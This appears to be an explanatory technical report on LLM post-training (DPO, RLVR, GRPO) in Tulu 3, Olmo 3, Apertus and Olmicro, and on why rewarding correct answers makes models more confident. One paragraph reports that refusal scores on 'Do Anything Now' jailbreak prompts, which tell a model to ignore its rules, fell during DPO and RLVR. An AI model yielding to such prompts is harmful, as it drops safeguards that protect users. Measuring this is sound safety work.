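Here y_c is the preferred response, y_r is the rejected one, and π_ref is the frozen SFT model. Tulu 3 uses a length-normalised version, which divides each logarithm by the number of tokens in the response, |y|:

−ln σ( (β ÷ |y_c|) ln(π_θ(y_c|x) ÷ π_ref(y_c|x)) − (β ÷ |y_r|) ln(π_θ(y_r|x) ÷ π_ref(y_r|x)) )

For example, suppose the preferred response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 100, and an update makes every token in both about 1% more probable. The model has learned nothing about which response is better. But the logarithms in the standard loss are 4 and 1, so at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55 only because the preferred response is longer. The normalised loss divides each logarithm by the response's length, so both terms equal 0.01β and cancel, and the loss stays at 0.69. People and language models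 that judge responses tend to favour long ones, and the normalisation makes it harder for the policy to learn that bias.

Both versions of the loss depend only on the gap between the two responses. With Tulu 3's setting of β = 5, the normalised loss falls to 0.64 if the preferred tokens become 1% more probable and the rejected ones 1% less. It also falls to 0.64 if the preferred tokens become 1% less probable and the rejected ones 3% less. DPO can therefore lower the loss while making both responses less likely, which moves probability to responses outside the pair.

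### Why Tulu 3 used DPO at this stage

Lambert and colleagues compared four algorithms on an early SFT checkpoint with an average score of 55.7. Standard DPO reached 55.2, PPO with a learned reward model reached 55.5 at best, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, reached 52.9. Only length-normalised DPO beat the starting checkpoint, with 57.3. The comparison somewhat favours length-normalised DPO, because they tried six settings for it, two each for PPO and SimPO, and one for standard DPO. Only two of the six settings beat the starting checkpoint and the worst scored 46.8, so tuning mattered at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

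Later in development, the Tulu 3 team compared DPO with PPO again, using the same preference data. PPO performed slightly worse, although they had trained its reward model only once and had not tuned it. They chose DPO because it needed much less computing time, which let them try many data mixtures. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (machines with eight GPUs each), and DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as much computing time. They kept PPO for RLVR.

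*Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, instead uses reinforcement learning against an open reward model for preference training, so the policy learns from rewards on its own responses rather than from a fixed set of pairs. It also subtracts a length penalty from positive rewards, which addresses the same bias as Tulu 3's normalised loss.

### What RLVR added

The RLVR stage uses 29,946 prompts: 7,473 from the GSM8K training set, 7,500 from the MATH training set and 14,973 with instruction constraints. The table gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares the tested model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. The safety score averages six tests of whether the tested model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

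| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |
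| Average | 60.6 → 64.7 → 65.1 | 72.6 → 76.2 → 76.2 | 77.5 → 79.6 → 80.7 |

The averages include other benchmarks, and the 405B average uses a different set from the smaller sizes. Elsewhere in the paper, the 8B averages are lower (64.4 rising to 64.8) because that comparison uses lower scores on one reasoning benchmark. The gain is still 0.4 points. At 8B, the three benchmarks that RLVR trained for gained a total of 6.3 points, while the other nine lost a total of about 1.5. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so its gain of 3.3 points is about 44 more correct answers. IFEval has 541 prompts, so its gain of 1.3 points is about seven more correct responses.

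These gains may overstate the improvement in mathematical skill. RLVR trained the model on the same kinds of problem as the tests, with the same worked examples before each question. The team also chose the final 8B checkpoint for its scores on MATH and IFEval. Results were more modest on a second set of benchmarks, which the team had kept out of all such decisions. The 8B model's score rose from 33.0 to 35.4 on DeepMind Mathematics and from 23.9 to 24.3 on IFEval-OOD, which has constraints that do not appear in IFEval. Its score on a set of 148 hard programming tasks fell from 9.5 to 7.4, a loss of about three tasks.

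Most of the fall in safety came from one test. On 300 harmful requests wrapped in "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell the model to ignore its rules, the 8B model's score fell from 69.7 to 62.0 during RLVR. It had already fallen from 88.3 to 69.7 during DPO. The RLVR data contain no safety prompts, so the reward does not discourage such losses. Only the KL penalty works against them, and it does so indirectly.

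RLVR added little at 70B, but that run was a weak test of the method. GSM8K scores were already close to the ceiling, and the KL divergence from the DPO model stayed well below 1 throughout, probably because the learning rate was low. A higher rate had made the divergence rise sharply and the average scores drop. The paper gives the KL coefficient β for this run as 0.07 in its list of settings but 0.7 in the text.

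For the 405B model, the team used only the MATH prompts, since the GSM8K score was close to its ceiling and the constraint prompts had not helped much in early runs. The MATH score rose by more than 5 points within 25 steps and by 7.4 points in total. DPO had lowered it by 3.5 points, so the final score is 3.9 points above that of the SFT checkpoint, and part of RLVR's gain may just reverse the drop from DPO. The team stopped after 75 steps because it lacked the computing power to continue, although the score was still rising.

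RLVR also used the most compute of any stage for the 8B model. The final runs took 192 GPU-hours for SFT, 80 for DPO and 520 for RLVR, plus 72 for the reward model that initialised PPO's value network. At 405B, the RLVR run took 46 hours on 256 GPUs. To save memory, the team paired the 405B policy with an 8B value network.

### Tests of the RLVR settings

Before the final runs, Lambert and colleagues tested variations of the RLVR stage, mostly training on GSM8K alone and starting from an experimental DPO checkpoint. These runs made about 13 passes through the 7,473 GSM8K training problems.

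Starting PPO's value network from a reward model worked best and raised both the GSM8K score and the average score. Starting it from the DPO model also improved on the initial checkpoint. Adding reward-model scores to the verifier's reward made the average scores noisier.

They also varied β from 0.1 down to 0.001. The further the policy moved from its starting point, the lower its average score usually fell. On GSM8K and MATH, moving further did not reliably increase reward even on the training problems. This is overoptimisation, in which the policy keeps changing in ways that the verifier does not penalise and its other abilities get worse. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K or 84.8 on IFEval, well above the released model, but they tended to do worse elsewhere. The gains in the table are modest partly because the team was training a general assistant and chose to give up some maths accuracy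 to keep its other skills.

The team also tried online DPO, in which the current model writes two responses to each prompt, a reward model picks the better one, and the current model trains on the pair. Like RLVR, this method uses the model's own latest output. It brought little or no gain on the maths benchmark GSM8K and worsened results on another, MATH. This suggests that fresh samples are of limited use without an accurate judgement of which ones are right, although the team didn't explore the method extensively.

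### OLMo 2 and the move to GRPO

In early 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) replaced PPO with GRPO, first in Tulu 3.1, an updated 8B model, and then in OLMo 2 32B. GRPO has no value network, so Ai2 no longer had to decide how to initialise one or train a reward model for that purpose. The order of the stages stayed the same. OLMo 2 1B, released that April, used an adapted version of the Tulu 3 SFT data, its own preference pairs, and Tulu 3's mix of maths and constraint prompts for RLVR.

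The change of base model mattered more to outside researchers. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 itself and published the training data, so they can search the data for a test question before crediting RLVR with the answer. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes a model's use of its internal representations, uses OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus because their developers had published both the training data and a checkpoint for each stage.

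### Three lines of Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three lines of post-training that start from one base model. Olmo 3 Think writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly and is meant for ordinary conversation and calling software functions. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, each model with its own data. Olmo 3 RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies RLVR straight to the base model. Think and Instruct come in 7B and 32B sizes, and RL-Zero in 7B only.

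The preference data also depended on the model's purpose. For Think, the developers used delta learning, which relies more on a clear gap in quality between the two responses than on the absolute quality of either. For Instruct, they added multi-turn conversations and adjusted response lengths to encourage short answers. They report that reinforcement learning then improved the model while keeping its answers short.

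Olmo 3 also expanded the last stage, adding code and general chat to the maths and instruction constraints that Tulu 3's verifiers covered. A program cannot verify chat responses, so the final stage of Olmo 3 Think is not pure RLVR, and a difference between its DPO and final checkpoints may come partly from the chat rewards. Olmo 3's developers used GRPO with several changes and left out the KL penalty.

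Reinforcement learning also ran for much longer. Post-training the original 32B Think model took about nine days, including roughly five for the final reinforcement learning runs. After the release, the team continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. It published the result, Olmo 3.1 Think, on 12 December 2025, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement. The extension alone used about 113,000 GPU-hours, nearly ten times as many as the RLVR run for Tulu 3 405B and three times as many as the team's trials of four learning rates for SFT. Olmo 3.1 Think scores 96.2 on MATH and 78.1 on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 49.2 and 0.9 for OLMo 2 32B Instruct. These differences reflect a new base model, new data and the long chains of reasoning as well as more reinforcement learning, so they do not isolate RLVR's contribution.

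The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without training on example responses or preference pairs, so any change from the base model comes from reinforcement learning. Most research on RLVR is harder to interpret because it starts from models with undisclosed training data, such as Qwen, whose scores can rise even with random rewards. Ettinger and colleagues removed from the RL-Zero prompts anything that overlapped with the base model's training data, then trained separate models on maths, code, instruction constraints and a general mix.

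Even so, RL-Zero can build on instructions and examples of written-out reasoning that the base model has already seen. The developers deliberately included both in a further 100 billion tokens of selected text, on which they trained the base model before post-training. RL-Zero still has to learn how to present an answer. In *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* (learnycurve), one of the people who worked on Olmo 3 recalls that the answer format caused odd evaluation scores, above all for RL-Zero, which had never learned to follow format instructions. If a maths score jumps early in such a run, part of the gain may therefore come from the checker being able to read more of the answers.

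### Should DPO come before RLVR?

Tulu 3 provides some direct evidence for running DPO before RLVR. Lambert and colleagues applied RLVR on GSM8K to a DPO checkpoint and to the weaker SFT checkpoint behind it. Both runs reached the same reward on the training problems, but at the same β the run from the SFT checkpoint moved further from its starting point. They attribute this to the SFT model having more to learn about this kind of problem. Starting from the stronger model also usually gave better results on the test set. Ettinger and colleagues likewise compared RLVR after SFT alone with RLVR after SFT and DPO. They conclude that preference tuning lets the model solve more than SFT alone does and prepares it for reinforcement learning.

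A second argument is that the stages improve different skills. Tulu 3 8B's AlpacaEval score rose by 21 points during DPO but by only one during RLVR, because no verifier measures whether a reply is helpful. DPO can damage skills that a verifier does measure, as the drop in the 405B model's MATH score shows, but a final RLVR stage can repair them. DPO also takes only 80 GPU-hours for the 8B model.

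*What Broke & Why* states that practitioners who train for reasoning or agent tasks often skip preference tuning, but they usually start from a finished instruct model whose developers have often done it already.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a recipe with the opposite order: SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, and then "charter alignment", a further preference-based stage. The table lists this order alongside the others.

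| Model | Stages after the base model |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 | SFT → DPO → RLVR |
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct | SFT → DPO → reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | RLVR |
| Apertus 1.5 | SFT → reinforcement learning → DPO → charter alignment |

Every training stage of Apertus 1.5 raised the overall average score, which went from 47.3 to 55.0 at 8B and from 52.2 to 61.2 at 70B. On benchmarks the developers had held out, the gains were about half as large at 8B and a third as large at 70B. Reinforcement learning produced most of the gains in reasoning and instruction following. It raised IFEval scores by 5.6 points at 8B and 7.3 at 70B, and scores on a planning benchmark by 5.1 and 11.4. DPO then raised AlpacaEval scores by 12.1 and 33.5 points, and tool-use scores by about 13 points at both sizes.

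The two stages thus seem to have much the same effects in either order: reinforcement learning improves tasks with checkable answers, and DPO improves conversation. Apertus 1.5 shows that a recipe can work well with DPO second, but not that this order is better, since the base model, data and verifiers all differ from Tulu 3's. A fair test would run both orders from one SFT checkpoint with the same data, and neither team reports one.

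The order of the stages does affect the final model's style, because the last stage can override earlier ones. At 70B, reinforcement learning shortened Apertus's average chat response from 367 tokens to 253, and DPO then lengthened it to 495. With the stages reversed, the final model might have been much terser. These changes in length also make checkpoints harder to compare when sequence confidence is a product of token probabilities.

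### Reinforcement learning on small base models

Ai2 has also released models small enough for a university group to repeat the whole training process. *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, presents five base models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all trained with the same three-stage recipe. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. The release includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints from base training, so researchers can apply the same post-training method to many checkpoints of one model and see how the earlier training affects the results.

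Ai2 also tested reinforcement learning directly on these base models, as it had for RL-Zero. oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports that this raised the 2.7B model's score from 37.4% to 77.3% on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. The model has less than 1% of Tulu 3 405B's parameters but scored above the larger model's 67.3% on the full benchmark, though the test conditions differ. Some of the 40-point rise may again come from learning the answer format. The result still shows that the method's role has changed a lot since Tulu 3 8B, which gained 1.7 points on MATH in its final stage.

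Olmicro was the first in a week of releases that Ai2 calls "Beyond the Model". Another release that week applies the open approach to agents. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a 4B research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments. A program generates both the environments and the search tasks.

According to *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, Ai2 published neither Olmicro's post-trained models nor the code that produced them. Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 do provide these. To compare Olmicro's confidence and diversity before and after reinforcement learning, researchers have to run that stage again.

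## Why would rewarding only correct answers make a model more certain?

The RLVR reward contains no term for confidence, so any change in a model's certainty must be a side effect of training for correct answers. Researchers have proposed several explanations. A model might learn always to guess. The highest reward might require one fixed response to each prompt. The training updates might favour answers that are already common. Or the model might settle on an answer while reasoning, so that the final answer only looks certain. These explanations concern different kinds of confidence, and one rests on a mathematical error.

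### Guessing costs nothing

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess scores 0.2 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than abstaining. In GRPO, if two of eight attempts are right, five are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets the same advantage of −0.58 as the wrong answers. Damani and colleagues make this argument against purely right-or-wrong rewards. If a wrong answer scored −0.25 instead, a guess with a 20% chance would score zero on average, and the model would do better to abstain whenever its chance was below 20%.

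The argument explains why RLVR might train a model to stop abstaining, but it doesn't show that the model would overstate its confidence. A model that added "I'm 20% sure" to its answer would get the same reward as one that claimed to be certain, because the verifier checks only the answer. Stated confidence could therefore drift in either direction.

The reward does affect sample agreement, because it changes how the model spreads its guesses. Suppose a model can't tell apart a large group of questions, such as questions about the birth years of obscure people. Its best guess is right 20% of the time and its second-best guess 10%. Always giving the best guess earns an average reward of 0.2, while alternating evenly between the two earns 0.15. The average reward is therefore highest when every sample gives the best guess, and sample agreement would then be 1 at an accuracy of 20%. This holds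 only while the questions look alike to the model, because it can memorise individual answers if it sees the same training questions often enough.

### Does the highest reward require a single response?

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the objective itself. For a single prompt, they write expected accuracy as the total probability the model gives to all correct complete responses. According to their proposition, any policy maximising this total puts probability 1 on a single response, unless the objective also contains an entropy term (a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out).

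The proposition is false whenever a prompt has more than one correct response. If A and B are both correct, a policy that always gives A gets a reward of 1, and so does one that always gives B or one that alternates between them. The proof uses a theorem from linear programming that if a linear function has a maximum over a region with flat sides and corners, it reaches that maximum at one or more corners. The corners here are the policies that give only one response. But the function can also reach its maximum elsewhere, and in this case every mixture of correct responses gets the maximum reward. The longer proof in the appendix shows that any distribution over correct responses is optimal, and it arrives at a single response only by considering the corners alone.

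The exception covers nearly all real prompts, since a model can word a correct solution in many ways. On these prompts, the model earns the highest reward by putting all its probability on correct responses, however it divides that probability among them. A single response is the only optimum when its expected reward is higher than that of every other response, as with the best guess in the birth-year example.

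A model can be certain without being overconfident. A model that gave one fixed, correct response to every training prompt would be fully certain on those prompts, and justifiably so. Overconfidence requires errors, which can come from new prompts, from training that stops short of the optimum, or from training questions that the model can't tell apart, as in the birth-year example.

### What a KL penalty does to the optimum

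With a KL penalty, the objective has one optimum. For a single prompt, the policy π maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))

Putting both terms under one logarithm turns this into

β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), where π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the same constant as in the DPO derivation, so the policy can change only the second term, which is highest when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*. Dividing its value for one response by its value for another gives

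π*(A) ÷ π*(B) = (π_ref(A) ÷ π_ref(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) ÷ β)

If A and B are both correct, their rewards are equal and the exponential is 1, so their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model. Only the odds of correct answers against wrong ones change.

Suppose a starting model gives answer A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, where A and B are correct and C is wrong. With a reward of 1 and β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives A with probability 0.625, B with 0.375 and C with less than one in a billion. Answer entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.66, entirely because the wrong answer has been almost eliminated. A policy that gave only A would have an entropy of 0.

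*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and the same result for equal rewards, but concludes that the objective often leads to collapse by construction. The conclusions differ mostly because the paper calls a policy diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability. If a starting model prefers one correct response to another by 999 to 1, the optimum keeps those odds, and the paper counts this as collapse, although by that standard the starting model had already collapsed. The result shows that a KL-regularised objective won't repair a lopsided starting distribution, but it doesn't show that the objective makes the distribution more lopsided.

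*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents collapse because every response that was possible at the start keeps some probability. The penalty prevents collapse only in a weak sense, since a response with a probability of one in a billion will never appear in practice.

GX-Chen and colleagues' argument is stronger when rewards differ. If two responses start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy makes it about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Rewards based only on correctness avoid this problem, but many recipes add small rewards or penalties for length and format. If B earned 0.1 more than A in the example, perhaps for being shorter, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 would give B 82% of the probability instead of 37.5%.

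Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues instead argue that the problem comes from the reverse KL divergence, which reinforcement learning implicitly minimises. Their ideal policy drops the wrong answers and keeps the relative odds of the correct ones, giving 0.625 and 0.375 in the example. Reinforcement learning misses this target, they argue, because the reverse KL divergence is averaged over the policy's own samples, so the policy can leave out parts of the target with little penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues reply to this general line of reasoning that such omissions are typical of models too simple to match the whole target, and that a flexible enough model can match it with either direction of the divergence. Whether a language model in training is flexible enough is an open question.

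Many RLVR runs use no KL penalty, including those of Ma and colleagues and Damani and colleagues. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that the formula for π* does not apply to such runs, although training on the model's own samples still tends to find solutions close to the starting model. The always-correct policy closest to the starting model again gives A a probability of 0.625 and B a probability of 0.375. But without the penalty, every mixture of A and B earns the same reward, so the result depends on the path training takes.

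### How training favours the more common answer

The simplest version of policy-gradient training shifts the odds between A and B in A's favor. Suppose each answer has its own logit. On average, one step changes that logit by the step size times the answer's probability times its advantage. The expected reward at the start is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2 and C has −0.8. With a step size of 1, A's logit rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, B's rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and C's falls by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Both correct answers become more likely, but A's logit rises more, only because the model samples A more often and training therefore reinforces it more often.

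| | A | B | C | A ÷ B | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.67 | 1.03 |
| After one step | 0.531 | 0.306 | 0.164 | 1.73 | 0.99 |
| After about 60 steps | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 3.7 | 0.57 |
| Optimum with a small KL penalty | 0.625 | 0.375 | nearly 0 | 1.67 | 0.66 |

By the time C has fallen to 1%, the model's odds of choosing A over B are well above those at the KL optimum. The drift then slows sharply, because the advantage of a correct answer equals the remaining probability of the wrong one. It would take tens of thousands more steps for B to fall below 1%.

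Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general rule behind this example. The logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a rate of pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ, where p is an outcome's probability and a its advantage. They conclude that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable, whatever the algorithm or regularisation. The example supports the direction of the drift, but not exponential growth or inevitable collapse. Its ratio grows much more slowly because the advantages shrink as accuracy rises. If all outcomes earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the ratio stays the same. A KL penalty also pulls the policy back towards the starting odds.

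The choice of algorithm also matters. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding rule for the natural policy gradient, a method that needs more computation because it corrects each step for how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities. Under this rule, each logit changes in proportion to the advantage alone. A and B have the same advantage, so their ratio would stay at 1.67. Real training matches neither idealised case, partly because all answers share the same weights, so we can't tell from theory alone how far the odds will drift.

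Sampling noise can make a model favour one of two equally likely correct answers. Suppose A and B are both correct and equally likely, C is wrong, and a group of eight attempts happens to contain five As, two Bs and one C. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.38, so A gets it five times and B twice. A step of size 1 then raises the ratio of A's probability to B's from 1 to 1.15. The model is now more likely to sample A in the next group, which makes another gain for A more likely.

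An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues fits this account. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. Across several KL coefficients and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, but not all did. The KL optimum would have preserved the starting odds between 1 and 2, so a run that settled on 2 cannot have reached it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how training proceeds than about its objective. Sinha and colleagues tested GRPO on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, and it likewise put most of its probability on one region, despite an entropy bonus.

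Clipping adds another bias toward tokens that are already likely. With the usual limit of 20% per batch, a correct token with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining at 0.012. A token at 0.9 never reaches the limit, because a 20% rise would take its probability above 1. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Token entropy was about 0.37 before training. With four updates per batch, it ended at 0.018 with clipping and 0.067 without, so clipping explains only a small part of the fall.

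They also tested the updates that raise token probabilities separately from those that lower them. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages brought entropy down to 0.015, while training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages raised it to 0.88. This suggests that reinforcing successful attempts, more than suppressing failed ones, makes the model more certain. They explain this the same way as in the example, that likely tokens appear in more samples and so receive more reinforcement.

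### Does a model trade entropy for accuracy?

Cui and colleagues derive a rule for when entropy falls. For a small step of size η in the simple one-logit-per-answer model,

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(ln π, π × A)

where A now stands for the advantage and the covariance is taken over the model's own samples. Entropy falls when likely answers tend to have high advantages, and it rises when unlikely answers do. For the first step in the table, the rule predicts a fall of 0.032, and the actual fall is 0.035. If C had been the only correct answer, the same kind of step would have raised entropy from 1.03 to 1.06. RLVR can therefore make a model less certain at first on problems where its usual answer is wrong. When Cui and colleagues sorted training problems by difficulty, the covariance was indeed smaller for harder ones.

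They derived the rule to explain what they had seen when they trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and code without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in token entropy and 76% of the gain in test performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. One curve fitted the results for each model:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is average token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the model and its training data. exp(H) is roughly the effective number of tokens the model chooses between at each point, so the relation means that accuracy rises linearly as this number falls, up to a maximum of b − a when entropy is zero. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 points in maths and 1.2 in code.

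Cui and colleagues describe this as the model trading entropy for reward. The fit is close, but it shows only that the two quantities moved together in runs without entropy control, and they note that the relation may not be universal. Jin and colleagues provide a counterexample, which shows that accuracy does not require a large loss of entropy. They added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. The trained model ended with an entropy of 0.31 and scored 34.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 31.4% for the run that ended at 0.018. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, the scores were almost equal, at 45.4% and 45.0%.

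Greater certainty may also cause some of the improvement in accuracy. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes training a model without an answer key by rewarding only low token entropy.

Such training can help when a model's most likely answer is usually right. In the three-answer example, moving all the probability to A would raise accuracy from 80% to 100% without any verifier. If a wrong answer were the most likely, moving all the probability to it would lower accuracy to zero.

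### When the final answer copies the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the probability of an answer is an average over all the working it might write:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer given reasoning)

In the prime-number example, the final answer had a token probability near 1 although repeated attempts often disagreed. Reasoning alone can create this gap. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts reason their way to 12 and 40% to 15, and the model then copies its conclusion into its final answer with probability 0.99. A model that answered directly with the same 60/40 split would give 12 a probability of about 0.6. Reasoning before answering can therefore raise sequence confidence from 0.6 to 0.99 without changing how often the model reaches each answer.

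Training directly rewards the model for accurately copying the answer from its reasoning. If it reasons correctly but writes down a different answer 5% of the time, it loses 5% of the reward it could have earned. The reward therefore favours a probability close to 1 for the copied answer, unlike when the model chooses between two correct answers.

Damani and colleagues found results that fit this explanation when they averaged the probabilities of the answer tokens in an RLVR model trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model was right 63% of the time and had an ECE of 0.36, which is what an average answer probability of about 0.99 would produce. The AUROC was still 0.72, so the small differences between probabilities near 1 helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

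The effect matters most when researchers compute sequence confidence from the final answer alone. If they include the reasoning, the score also depends on how predictable each step was, and the drift towards common tokens affects it more.

### Why certainty might spread to other tasks

None of these mechanisms directly explains overconfidence on tasks outside the training data. Ma and colleagues argue that because a model's logits change continuously with its input, a model that is almost certain on a training prompt will also be almost certain on sufficiently similar prompts. But correctness can change abruptly, since altering one number in a problem can change the answer. The argument is sound for small changes, but it gives no estimate of how far the certainty extends and does little to explain overconfidence when a model moves from algebra to history.

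Jin and colleagues found some evidence that the sharpening spreads beyond the subject used in training. They trained a model only on maths, yet its token entropy also fell on non-maths prompts, though by less than on maths prompts. Prompt entropy was only weakly related to whether the model then answered correctly, so the result is not evidence that the training produces overconfident answers. During training, lower entropy went with better scores on a coding benchmark (a rank correlation of −0.89) but with worse scores on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval (0.63).

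The reasons this certainty spreads to other tasks remain conjecture. All tasks use the same weights, so an update that makes the model more decisive in algebra may do the same elsewhere. The model might also learn a general habit of committing to one definite answer, because every training problem has one and none rewards expressing doubt. A learned habit should weaken if the training mix includes questions that reward abstaining, but an effect of shared weights could persist.

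## How does confidence change from stage to stage in Tulu 3?

Every post-training stage of Tulu 3 8B made the model more confident in both its right and wrong answers. Huang and colleagues found this by asking the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints the same factual questions. RLVR raised confidence the least by most measures. Earlier studies had mostly compared a base model with a finished assistant.

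### Base models before post-training

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that base models can be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that the probabilities they give to A, B, C and D often match how frequently those answers are right. Their work and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 also raised the concern that training on human feedback damages this calibration. Tian and colleagues found that such training generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's token probabilities. They suggest that reinforcement learning encourages a model to put its probability on the most preferred answer, whereas pretraining teaches it to match how often each answer occurs.

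For the chat version of Llama 2 70B, Tian and colleagues found that the probabilities the model stated were better calibrated than sample agreement on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, with expected calibration errors of 0.071 and 0.151 respectively. The stated probabilities were worse at ranking answers, however, so a user who kept only the most confident answers would have done better with sample agreement.

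Multiple-choice results are weak evidence about free-form answers, which a model can word in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured how often a model's sampled answers agreed, counting differently worded answers with the same meaning as one. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any of the three styles.

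Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that followed. Suppose a type of question has two possible answers, and the model gives one of them a probability of 70% when that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. A model that has to work through a problem first often can't, which would explain why step-by-step reasoning breaks the calibration.

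A right-or-wrong reward provides no such correction, since a model earns the most reward by always giving its most likely answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that reinforcement learning would break calibration, and the post-trained models fit the prediction. But post-trained models have usually been through SFT as well, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one stage.

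### Four checkpoints and 22,267 questions

Huang and colleagues used 12,509 questions from PopQA, many of them about obscure people and works, and 9,758 from TriviaQA. Each model answered by greedy decoding, and a program compared the answer with a list of accepted names. Confidence was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Answers averaged between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens at every checkpoint, so differences in length should matter little.

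In the table, a confident answer is one that scored at least 0.95. The first-token margin is the gap between the two highest logits when the model begins its answer. The third row is calculated from the first two.

| | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence errors | 63 | 258 | 621 | 852 |
| Confident correct answers (share of all questions) | 6.49% | 13.25% | 21.29% | 24.62% |
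| Share of confident answers that are wrong | 4.2% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 13.5% |
| First-token entropy | 3.625 | 2.818 | 2.150 | 1.936 |
| First-token margin | 1.256 | 1.465 | 1.776 | 2.024 |

At most about 5% of a calibrated model's confident answers should be wrong. The base model meets this standard, but the three later checkpoints do not. Most of the growth in confidence was still justified, because confident correct answers rose by about 4,000 from the base model to the final model, while confident wrong answers rose by 789.

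The 5% standard follows a convention of treating the geometric mean as the chance that the answer is right. But a three-token answer with a geometric mean of 0.95 has a probability of 0.86 as a complete string (0.95³), and an error rate of 13% is less clearly excessive by that measure. The rise from 4% to 13% does not depend on this convention, although it may partly reflect which questions moved above the cutoff.

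### How much did RLVR add?

High-confidence errors grew about fourfold during SFT, 2.4-fold during DPO and by 37% during RLVR. Over the same stages, the share of confident answers that were wrong rose by 3.9, 3.5 and 1.9 percentage points, and first-token entropy fell by 0.81, 0.67 and 0.21. RLVR had the smallest effect on all three measures, but in absolute terms it added more high-confidence errors than SFT (231 versus 195), and it widened the first-token margin slightly more.

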